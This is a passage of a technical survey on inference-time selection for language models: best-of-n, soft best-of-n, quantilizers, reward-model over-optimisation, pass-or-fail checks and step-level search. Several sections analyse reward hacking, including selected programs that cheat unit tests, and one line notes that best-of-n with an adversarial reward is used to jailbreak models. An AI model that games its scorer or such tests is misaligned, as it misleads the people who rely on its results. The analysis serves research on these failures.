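The best-of-n distribution is the regularised optimum for the reward log U(y) with β = 1/(n − 1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the best-of-n and regularised densities in this way to find when they coincide. Every distribution is the optimum of some reward, but this reward comes from a ranking the reward model supplied in advance. Best-of-n therefore optimises a transformed score, which is very low for the worst traces and almost flat among the best. At moderate n, it mainly removes bad traces and hardly distinguishes between good ones.

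Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" for achieving a high win rate. For a given divergence, the distribution with the highest win rate is proportional to p·exp(c·U), where the constant c sets the divergence. They find that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below this optimum for every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where their equations give 67.6 per cent for the optimum and 66.7 for best-of-n. At n = 4, the figures are 80.4 and 80.0.

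The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, so it is a good approximation for long traces with distinct scores and a poor one for pass-or-fail tests. It also concerns win rate, which depends only on ranks. If the size of the score matters, best-of-n can be far from optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The best of four draws has an average reward of 0.24, whereas the regularised optimum reaches 0.32 at the same divergence. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it ignores the fact that the third output's reward is five times the second's. It comes close to the optimum only at around 50 draws, when it nearly always finds the third output.

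Two distributions may also have similar average scores and still behave differently. For our six traces, the regularised optimum with β = 0.148 and best-of-4 are both 0.61 nats from the model, and their average scores are 0.76 and 0.75. But the optimum returns the wrong trace E 26 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for best-of-4, and a correct trace 63 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent. The optimum uses the size of E's score, which is unusually high, while best-of-n uses only its rank, which is first. Best-of-4 does better here because the reward model is wrong about E. If E had been correct, ignoring the size of its score would have been a disadvantage.

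In experiments with dialogue models, Gui and colleagues similarly found that estimated KL divergence, as a measure of side effects, did not reflect large differences in response length. Best-of-n with eight draws achieved a high win rate while changing the length little. The divergence limits how much a distribution changes overall, but not which properties of the text change.

### Soft best-of-n

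A small change lets a program approach the regularised optimum for the actual score. Soft best-of-n also draws n traces, but instead of always returning the best one, it chooses at random and gives trace i the probability

exp(r_i/λ) / Σ exp(r_j/λ),

where the sum runs over the n traces. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, all n traces are equally likely and the procedure becomes plain sampling.

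For a fixed λ, the output distribution approaches the one proportional to p·exp(r/λ) as n grows, because the sum in the denominator, divided by n, becomes a better estimate of the normalising constant Z. Jiao and colleagues point out that this limit is also the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = λ. If the score is the model's own log-probability, the limit is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/λ. The same algorithm can therefore sharpen the model's likelihood or optimise an external objective, depending on the scorer.

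*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves how fast this happens. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the target t from the distribution that the program actually samples is at most

sinh²( 1/(2λ) ) / n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. At λ = 0.5, about 140 draws guarantee an error below 0.01 nats. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 draws. A sharply tilted target puts much of its weight on high-scoring traces that the model rarely writes, and the program cannot choose them until it has drawn them.

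*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the output distribution of soft best-of-n is always closer to the model than the target distribution is. A user who sets a low λ with a small n will therefore get a milder search than the formula for the target specifies.

### What the base model still contributes

A search that selects from n samples can return only what the model has written. It can return trace y only if at least one of the draws is y, so

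q(y) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(y))^n ≤ n · p(y).

This proves that drawing n samples raises the probability of any output at most n-fold. The proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses among the samples, so it covers soft best-of-n, voting, and even a scorer designed to find the worst output. The bound also means that the KL divergence can't exceed log n.

For ordinary best-of-n, we can see how close a trace comes to this limit by factorising U^n − L^n:

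q(y) = p(y) · ( U^(n−1) + U^(n−2)·L + … + L^(n−1) ).

The bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so it can't exceed n. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, factors it into U^(n−1) and a correction between 1 and n. Only traces ranked near the top gain a factor close to n. In our example at n = 4, E gains a factor of 3.77 and D a factor of 2.93.

The bound also applies to sets of traces. If a model writes a program that cheats a unit test once in 10,000 samples, the best of 100 samples will cheat at most about 1 per cent of the time, even if the scorer always ranks cheating programs highest. Likewise, if the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a perfect scorer choosing from 100 samples will find a correct solution only about 1 per cent of the time. No scorer can make best-of-n more accurate than pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n samples is correct.

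A partial converse also holds. If a target distribution gives no trace more than M times its probability under the model, a program can sample from it by rejection sampling. The program draws a trace y from the model, accepts it with probability t(y)/(M·p(y)), and repeats until it accepts one. This takes M draws on average. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses an approximate version with a fixed number of draws to analyse best-of-n. In the earlier example, the model is right 20 per cent of the time and the target raises this to 65 per cent. The target multiplies the probability of correct traces by 3.24, so ten draws produce an accepted trace 97 per cent of the time. The number of draws a search needs therefore depends largely on how rare its preferred traces are under the model.

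A search can get around the n-fold bound by changing the model's distribution as it runs. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) uses part of its sampling budget to draw ordinary traces and scores them with a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a trace. For each problem, it then fits a temperature and a small shift in the model's next-token scores to make the best of these traces more probable, and draws the remaining samples from the adjusted distribution. On MATH500, with a score-weighted form of best-of-n, four small models were at least as accurate with 64 traces under this method as with 256 ordinary ones. The bound still holds for the second batch relative to the adjusted distribution, so a trace may gain more than n-fold in probability over the original model.

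Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that their adjustment helps, but it has a flaw. Let r₁ be the highest possible score, r₂ the second highest, and p₁ the model's probability of the top-scoring output. They present

r₁ − (1 − p₁)^n · (r₁ − r₂)

as a lower bound on the expected score of best-of-n. It is actually an upper bound, because when the draws miss the top output, the best remaining score is r₂ at most and may be lower. In our example it gives 0.82 at n = 4, while the true average is 0.75. Raising p₁ therefore raises a ceiling on the expected score, which does not guarantee that the score itself rises. The experimental gains don't depend on this argument.

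### Quantilizers

The idea of limiting a search by tying it to a base distribution predates its use with language models. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by their expected score and samples from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action, so that strange actions remain rare even if the score favours them.

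A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. For any non-negative cost function c(a), the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost function is. The n-fold bound gives best-of-n the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

With our six traces, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 keeps all of E and D and half of C. It returns a correct trace with probability 0.84 and E with probability 0.16, four times E's original share. For best-of-4, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15. Neither method can raise a trace's probability more than fourfold, but the quantilizer raises everything in the top quarter by that full factor and drops the rest. By Taylor's optimality result, no other distribution with the same limit has a higher average score.

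If we measure distance by KL divergence instead, best-of-n has the higher win rate at a given distance. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws traces until one scores above a threshold. If a fraction q of traces score above the threshold, the procedure is equivalent to a q-quantilizer, with a divergence of log(1/q) and a win rate of 1 − q/2. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats and a win rate of 0.80. At the same divergence, rewind-and-repeat has a q of 0.53 and a win rate of 0.74. But rewind-and-repeat has the higher win rate for the same average amount of computation. With the threshold set to accept the top quarter of traces, it needs four draws on average and has a win rate of 0.875. Which method is better depends on whether one wants to limit the average change in the distribution, the largest change in any one probability, or the amount of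 computation.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee is useful. He splits true performance into the score and an unknown remainder that the score leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the remainder can be very negative but has an upper limit, which means the score can badly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score can underrate actions without limit, the guarantee disappears. In three simulated control tasks with flawed scores, agents trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw each time, and quantilizers did better. However, a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of human demonstrations in only one task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

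The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the base distribution, because multiplying a risk by 100 may be acceptable only if the risk is small. Beirami and colleagues note that people use best-of-n with an adversarial reward to jailbreak models, or get them to produce text that their safety training discourages. If a model writes such text once in a thousand samples, a few thousand draws will usually include it.

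Repeated selection weakens the bound further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a program chooses the best of four continuations at each of ten steps, the probability of a complete trace can rise by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, even though the program generates only 40 continuations. Selecting among whole traces is safer in this respect but takes a lot of computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which considers using a generative model as the base distribution, expresses doubt that the benefit justifies the computation. For best-of-n, each doubling of the number of draws raises the upper limit on divergence from the model by at most about 0.7 nats.

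## What happens when the reward model is wrong

A reward model's score equals a trace's true quality plus an error. Best-of-n returns the trace with the highest score, which can be high because the trace is good or because the reward model overrates it. Even if the errors average zero over all traces, the errors of the selected traces tend to be positive. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually exceeds what the item is worth.

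In our six-trace example, best-of-n returns a correct trace if the highest-scoring draw is B, C or D, which has probability 0.96^n − 0.46^n.

| Draws | Average reward-model score | Probability of returning E | Probability of a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The score rises throughout, but accuracy peaks at four draws and then falls far below that of plain sampling. The reward model's one mistake, giving trace E a high score, causes the whole decline.

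This decline is known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published an early measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed reward model as the standard of true quality and trained others on its preferences. As they optimised harder against the trained models, the fixed model's score first rose and then fell.

### Which errors do the most harm

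The harm from reward model errors depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The expected quality of a trace is then half its score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. The highest-scoring of 100 traces has an average quality of 1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has 2.7, compared with 2.5 and 3.9 for a perfect reward model. These errors have light tails (extreme values are very rare), and they make the search less efficient without reversing its gains.

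If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, a trace with a high score s has an expected quality of only about 2/s. A trace that scores 20 has an expected quality of about 0.1, because such a high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. Drawing more traces raises the winning score, so the winner's average quality rises at first and then falls back towards that of a plain sample.

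Independent errors cannot make best-of-n worse than plain sampling. That happens, as in our example, only if the reward model overrates bad traces in particular. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still end in reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed.

### When quality must rise and then fall

Khalaf and colleagues try to prove that the pattern is inevitable. They rank traces by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average true reward of the traces at rank u. If every trace is very improbable, best-of-n returns rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

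f(n) = ∫ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Their theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, f either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Then f is 0.59 for one draw, 0.37 for three, 0.71 for 25 and 0.37 for 100, so f changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

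The theorem does hold if g has a single peak. For any level c, g − c then changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. Averaging over the densities n·u^(n−1) cannot add sign changes, so f − c also changes sign at most twice, and f cannot have two peaks. True reward must then rise and later fall if a second draw helps and the traces at the very top of the ranking are worse than the average that best-of-n reaches at some smaller n. Our example meets both conditions, since a second draw raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.71 and the top trace is wrong.

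Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point by setting the derivative of f to zero:

∫ g(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

In our example, g is 1 between 0.46 and 0.96 and 0 elsewhere. The integral is then 0.96^n · log 0.96 − 0.46^n · log 0.46, which is zero at n = 4.0. For a real model, the program needs a sample of traces with both reward-model scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to ranks, replaces the integral with a sum, and solves for n. A similar equation sets the temperature of soft best-of-n.

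HedgeTune therefore depends on having a way to measure true quality for a calibration sample, perhaps with a stronger judge that costs more to run, and on new problems resembling those in the sample. It also needs many labelled traces, because the decline depends on the highest-ranked traces, and a small sample contains very few of them.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small older model, and made the score misleading for the top-ranked responses. When only the top 5 per cent were affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. In a second test, they trained reward models on another reward model's preferences, in some runs with 25 per cent label noise. Where the trained model conflicted with the true reward throughout, the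 best setting was plain sampling. Both tests support the mechanism, but neither used reasoning traces, so they do not show where true reward peaks for reasoning problems.

### Coverage and what no selection rule can overcome

Stopping at the right n avoids the decline, but another way of using the same samples might do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any procedure can do if it can draw samples and see their reward scores and their probabilities under the language model. They describe the reward model by its mean squared error ε² over plain samples.

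That average can hide the errors that matter most to a search. If true reward is 1 for our correct traces and 0 for the wrong ones, the mean squared error is 0.17. Trace A contributes 44 per cent of it but does little harm, while trace E, which does more harm, contributes only 21 per cent.

Their second quantity, coverage, describes how well the language model already represents good traces. Let t be a better distribution that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

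C = Σ t(y) · t(y)/p(y),

which is the average, over traces drawn from t, of how many times more probable they are under t than under the model. It equals 1 when t is the model's own distribution, and a high value means poor coverage. If t is the model's distribution restricted to correct traces, C is 1 divided by the model's accuracy, or 2 in our example.

The two quantities combine through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average error on traces from t to √(C·ε²). A reward model that is accurate on typical traces can therefore be much less accurate on rare good ones. Huang and colleagues prove that no procedure can fully escape this. For every procedure and every value of C from 16 upwards that the model permits, there is a case in which the average true reward falls short of that of some t, with coverage coefficient at most C, by at least

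¼ · √(C·ε²).

If ε is 0.05 and C is 100, as when a model is right 1 per cent of the time, the worst-case loss is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra computation cannot lower this minimum, because the scores lack the information needed to do so.

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε,

up to constant factors and provided that n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as the program becomes more likely to have drawn a good trace. The second grows because best-of-n can raise a trace's probability up to n-fold, which allows the reward model to overrate the returned traces by up to √n·ε on average. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss really does grow at this rate.

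Even with the best n, the guarantee for best-of-n is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3) rather than (C·ε²)^(1/2). When C·ε² is 0.01, these are 0.22 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap disappears if t gives no trace much more than C times its probability under the model. Restricting the model to correct traces meets this condition, because it multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n may therefore be close to optimal on problems where answers are simply right or wrong.

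Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the distribution

t(y) = p(y) · max{ 0, (r(y) − λ)/β },

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This target maximises the average score minus β times the χ²-divergence from the model, which equals half of (C − 1). Probability thus grows in proportion to the score above a threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The program draws N traces, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then samples from the target by rejection sampling. If it accepts none of the traces, it returns one further sample.

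With β = 0.11, λ is 0.50 in our example, and the target returns a correct trace 84 per cent of the time and E 16 per cent of the time. More draws bring the program closer to these figures instead of shifting weight to E, because β sets the strength of the selection and N affects only how closely the program matches the target. The problem returns if β is too small, and at 0.006 or below the target always returns E.

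With the right β, the algorithm matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, but choosing that β requires ε and C, which are normally unknown. If the algorithm does better than the guarantee at small N, its accuracy may fall as N grows, though not below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with best-of-n on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 8,192 draws per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to plain sampling, while their algorithm raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the two largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1 and 13.1 per cent, and their algorithm by 12.0 and 12.4 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours their algorithm, because they report results for its best β but use a fixed n for best-of-n. The algorithm seems more useful for protecting against a poor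 reward model than for getting extra accuracy from a good one.

### Checks that only pass or fail

Unit tests and many other checks return a verdict instead of a ranking, and their mistakes have a different effect. Suppose that a sample is correct with probability c, that the check accepts a correct sample with probability τ, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability f. Any sample then passes with probability s = τc + f(1 − c). If a program draws N samples and returns a random one of those that pass, it succeeds with probability

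(τc/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives this formula and a more general one for several language models. The first factor is the precision of the check, which is the share of passing samples that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes. Drawing more samples therefore never reduces the chance of success on any one problem, but that chance cannot exceed the precision.

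If c is 0.20, τ is 1 and f is 0.05, the cap is 83 per cent. On a harder problem with c = 0.01 and the same check, it falls to 17 per cent because wrong samples are much more common. A program that keeps drawing samples until one passes the check will eventually return an answer to the harder problem too, but it will usually be wrong.

This matters when a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose half the problems are of each kind, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1 point. The average score peaks at 0.17 points with seven draws and falls to almost zero with unlimited draws. Accuracy never falls, but extra draws increasingly produce wrong answers to problems where the program would otherwise have returned nothing.

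In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured both effects on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the check and much larger test suites to decide whether a passing program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

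Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because a smaller share of their passing programs was correct than of GPT-4o's unfiltered programs. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted four points for a wrong program that passed and gave one for a correct program, the best number of draws was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models tested. Without the penalty, scores levelled off with more draws instead of falling. The models are old and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but any check that accepts wrong answers caps the accuracy that more draws can reach.

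Iyengar finds that a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests if it comes from a stronger model. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so the share of wrong ones among those that pass can still fall.

More checks help only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 80 per cent of the time, accepts each of half the wrong answers 60 per cent of the time, and always rejects the other wrong answers. If half of all answers are correct, 73 per cent of the answers it accepts in a single judgement are correct. A majority vote over very many judgements lowers this to 67 per cent, because it accepts all the correct answers but also every wrong answer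 that the judge accepts more often than not. In general, repeating the check lowers precision if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar reports that real judges met this condition on MATH500 but not on GPQA.

The right number of draws and checks therefore depends on error rates that vary between problems. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a small labelled sample and uses them to divide a budget among language models, draws and checks. The paper, a single-author preprint, reports results within 0.8 percentage points of the best division chosen in hindsight across seven benchmarks. Every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Like HedgeTune, SPLIT assumes that the labelled problems resemble the new ones.

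### Penalising unfamiliar traces

A remedy that needs no correctness labels is to penalise unusual traces, since a reward model is most likely to err on text unlike its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary samples from the language model. Because this network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar text, they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each trace's score and return the trace with the highest adjusted score.

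They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 draws. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks show how well it transfers. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws and the accuracy at 512 draws, in per cent.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
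| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy still falls by 1.5 points, though the paper describes steady improvement. More surprisingly, the last row shows that choosing the most familiar trace, without using the score, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to what the language model usually writes, and the reward model added something only on GSM8K.

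The method assumes that good answers look typical. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave its top score among 1,000 responses to a long wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty favoured a short correct answer in the required format, so some of the gain may come from formatting rather than reasoning. The method would probably pass over an unusual but correct proof, and it would not penalise a familiar kind of mistake. The results come from one small language model and mainly from one weak reward model, so they are little evidence of how much the method would add to a strong reward model.

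### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Best-of-n becomes more aggressive with every extra draw. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, show that, if scores are roughly normal and under some other strong assumptions, it resembles sampling from the target p·exp(r/β) with

β ≈ σ/√(2 · log n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. As n grows, β shrinks and the search relies more and more on the reward model. Their method, QAlign, fixes β in advance and uses extra computation only to sample from that target more accurately.

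It uses the same kind of Markov chain as Karan and Du's power sampler, except that the language model rewrites the trace from a random position by plain sampling. The program accepts the new trace with probability

min{ 1, exp( (r(new) − r(old))/β ) · length(old)/length(new) }.

The model's probabilities cancel because the model generated the new text. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position. The program therefore needs only the texts and their scores, and could run on a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable. At the end, the program takes a majority vote over the final answers in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, returns the trace most similar to the others.

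Faria and Smith report that QAlign, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, raised accuracy relative to a single sample by 35 per cent on GSM8K and by 98 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, a variant with altered problems. It also beat best-of-n, whose accuracy declined with more computation. But QAlign differs from best-of-n both in the distribution it samples from and in its use of voting. Weighted voting is a fairer comparison because it can have the same target while using ordinary samples, and QAlign beat it too. This suggests that steering samples towards high scores improves accuracy beyond what voting contributes.

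A fixed target still contains the reward model's errors. If β is too small, the wrong answer 9 wins in our example, as it did in weighted voting, and a longer chain makes that result more certain. QAlign therefore assumes that someone has chosen a β at which the reward model is still trustworthy. Huang and colleagues add that this exponential target can fall short of the best possible guarantee whatever the value of β.

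### Where more draws keep helping

Formal proof checkers avoid the problem because they accept only valid proofs. They may reject a correct proof, for example by running out of time, but the program can then sample another. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as the main case in which false positives do not limit what resampling can achieve. However, the checker verifies only the formal statement, so if that statement misrepresents the original question, a valid proof does not answer it.

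Good reward models may also be safe to use with as many draws as people can practically run. Huang and colleagues found that, with their two largest reward models, best-of-n was still far more accurate than plain sampling on GSM8K after 8,192 draws, though these results do not show whether accuracy had peaked with fewer draws.

For pass-or-fail checks, Iyengar bounds how much accuracy is lost to false positives. With N draws, the loss compared with the same check without false positives is at most N times the average rate at which the check accepts wrong answers. If it accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, the loss with 100 draws is at most one percentage point. At 10,000 draws, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

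## Scoring and pruning reasoning step by step

Best-of-n writes every trace to the end before scoring any, even if a trace goes wrong in its second line. A program that could score unfinished traces could drop the bad ones early and explore the good ones further. The scores usually come from a process reward model, which rates a trace step by step. A step may be a line, a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens. We call the text up to the end of a step a prefix.

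### The score an exact search would need

Suppose that we want to sample whole traces from the target p·exp(r/β), but have to choose one step at a time. The target probability of a prefix h is the sum of the target probabilities of all the traces that begin with it:

t(h) = p(h) · V(h) / Z,  with V(h) = E[ exp(r(y)/β) | h ].

The expectation is over completions of h by plain sampling. Dividing this expression for a longer prefix by the same expression for a shorter one gives the rule for the next step s:

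t(s | h) = p(s | h) · V(h, s) / V(h).

A program that could compute V exactly could therefore draw an exact sample from the target by writing a single trace, step by step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls V the value function and starts its analysis from this rule.

If the reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, V depends only on c(h), the chance that plain sampling from h reaches a correct answer:

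V(h) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · c(h).

As β approaches zero, the target becomes the model's distribution restricted to correct traces, and the relative weight of a prefix becomes its chance of success.

Exact values would save a lot of computation. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and no error can be repaired. Only about one whole trace in a million is correct. With exact values, the program rejects each wrong step as soon as it appears, so it needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total.

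Real searches depart from the rule in two ways. First, many process reward models estimate something other than V. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that predict the chance of reaching the right answer from models that predict whether a step is correct. These predictions can differ. For example, restating the problem is a correct step, but it doesn't make the right answer more likely. A small slip is an incorrect step, but it barely lowers the chance of success if the model usually corrects it later.

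The second departure from the formula is that many searches keep the highest-scoring prefix instead of sampling one. If two equally likely prefixes have success chances of 0.4 and 0.6, an exact sampler keeps the first 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, while a search for the highest score always keeps the second. If the program then finishes the trace by plain sampling, always keeping the second prefix gives 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for sampling the prefix. If the scorer swaps the two values, the accuracies become 40 and 48 per cent. Sampling the prefix therefore gives up some accuracy when the scores are right but loses less when they are wrong.

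The difference is larger in our six-trace example, where B, C and D share a first step. With the reward-model scores and β = 0.5, V is 3.98 for the shared step and 6.69 for the first step of E, the overrated wrong trace. The exact sampler also uses the model's probabilities, so it chooses the shared step 60 per cent of the time and E's first step 8 per cent. A search that keeps the prefix with the highest V chooses E's first step whenever it is among the candidates.

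### Beam search, tree search and sequential Monte Carlo

Three families of algorithms use step scores.

| | Guided beam search | Monte Carlo tree search | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands | every kept prefix, by several sampled steps | one promising prefix at a time | every prefix, by one sampled step |
| Scores | each new prefix | each new prefix, and passes the result back to the prefixes it grew from | each new prefix, relative to its previous score |
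| Keeps | the highest-scoring prefixes | the whole tree | a random selection in proportion to the weights, with copies |
| Returns | the best finished trace, or a vote | the best finished trace, or a vote | a finished trace drawn by weight, or a vote |

Guided beam search works like ordinary beam search with an outside score in place of sequence probability. The model's probabilities determine which steps become candidates but not which candidates are kept. With a beam width of 1, the program keeps only the highest-scoring of several candidates at each step.

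Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to expand by going down the tree from the problem statement. At each branching point it takes the branch with the highest value of

average score + a · √( log N / n ),

where N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and a is a constant. The second term favours neglected branches, so one bad early score need not exclude a branch for good. After many visits, however, most of the effort goes to the branches with the highest average scores, so this too is a search for a maximum.

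Sequential Monte Carlo is designed to sample. Power-SMC applies it to the model's own probabilities, but it works equally well with an outside score. Let V̂ be the scorer's estimate of V. The program starts with N copies of the problem and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each prefix by one step sampled from the language model.
2. It gives each new prefix the weight V̂(new)/V̂(old).
3. It draws N prefixes from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

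If five of ten prefixes have a 0.4 chance of success and the other five have a 0.6 chance, the new set contains on average four of the first kind and six of the second, which matches the formula.

The weights along a trace multiply to V̂(finished trace)/V̂(start), because all the scores in between cancel. With enough prefixes, errors in the intermediate scores therefore do not change the distribution the program samples from, provided the scorer never gives zero to a prefix that can still succeed. Errors in the score of the finished trace do change it, because that score defines the target. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the intermediate score affects only the variance of the weights, and that the exact V minimises this variance.

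"Enough prefixes" can be a very large number. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that, with exact intermediate scores, the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most

H · √(C/N),

where H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step. This distance runs from 0 to 1. For 20 steps and C = 2, the formula gives 5 with 32 prefixes, which guarantees nothing, and it takes 80,000 prefixes to guarantee 0.1. The bound may be pessimistic, but they also prove that even with exact scores the number of prefixes must grow at least as fast as √H. The one-trace sampler described above avoids this cost in that special case.

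### How selection compounds

Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, and this bound multiplies when a program selects at every step. Choosing among four candidates at each of 20 steps generates about as much text as sampling four whole traces, but it raises the bound from 4 to 4²⁰, or about 10¹². The bounds on KL divergence add across steps, so 0.64 nats for one best-of-four choice becomes 12.7 nats for 20. Best-of-n with whole traces would need about 900,000 samples to reach a KL bound of 12.7 nats.

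These figures are upper limits, and a real search may diverge far less from the model. When only one continuation is plausible, the four candidates are nearly identical and choosing among them changes little. A search can also be accurate without a large divergence. If the model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, restricting it to correct traces gives a divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats, however many steps the solution has. But step-level selection lacks the whole-trace bound's protection against rare outputs. Even if the model writes a harmful output only once in a billion traces, the upper limit on that output's probability after 20 choices among four exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

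Small errors in the scores can also accumulate when the program samples by the exact rule with an estimate in place of V. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, which a model writes with equal probability. The target consists of all the sequences without a *c*, so *a* and *b* should be equally common. Suppose the estimate is 10 per cent too high for every prefix that ends in *a*. The program then writes *a* 52.4 per cent of the time, or about 524 times in 1,000 letters instead of 500. That gap is one and a half standard deviations, so the output distribution is clearly different from the target. However, every sequence still satisfies the requirement, so sampling from the wrong distribution does not necessarily produce wrong answers.

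In their second example, the score is correct but one step late, so it cannot distinguish between candidates for the current step, and the program ends up sampling from the unguided model. Such a score could still show that the previous step was a mistake, and Rohatgi and colleagues use this in their algorithm, VGB. It moves at random through the tree of prefixes, sometimes adding a step and sometimes deleting the last one. They choose the move probabilities so that, in the long run, finished traces follow the target even if the intermediate scores are wrong. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched its target better than simpler samplers did. These tasks are much simpler than long mathematical arguments. VGB also has to make its moves one at a time.

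### When dead ends outscore the right path

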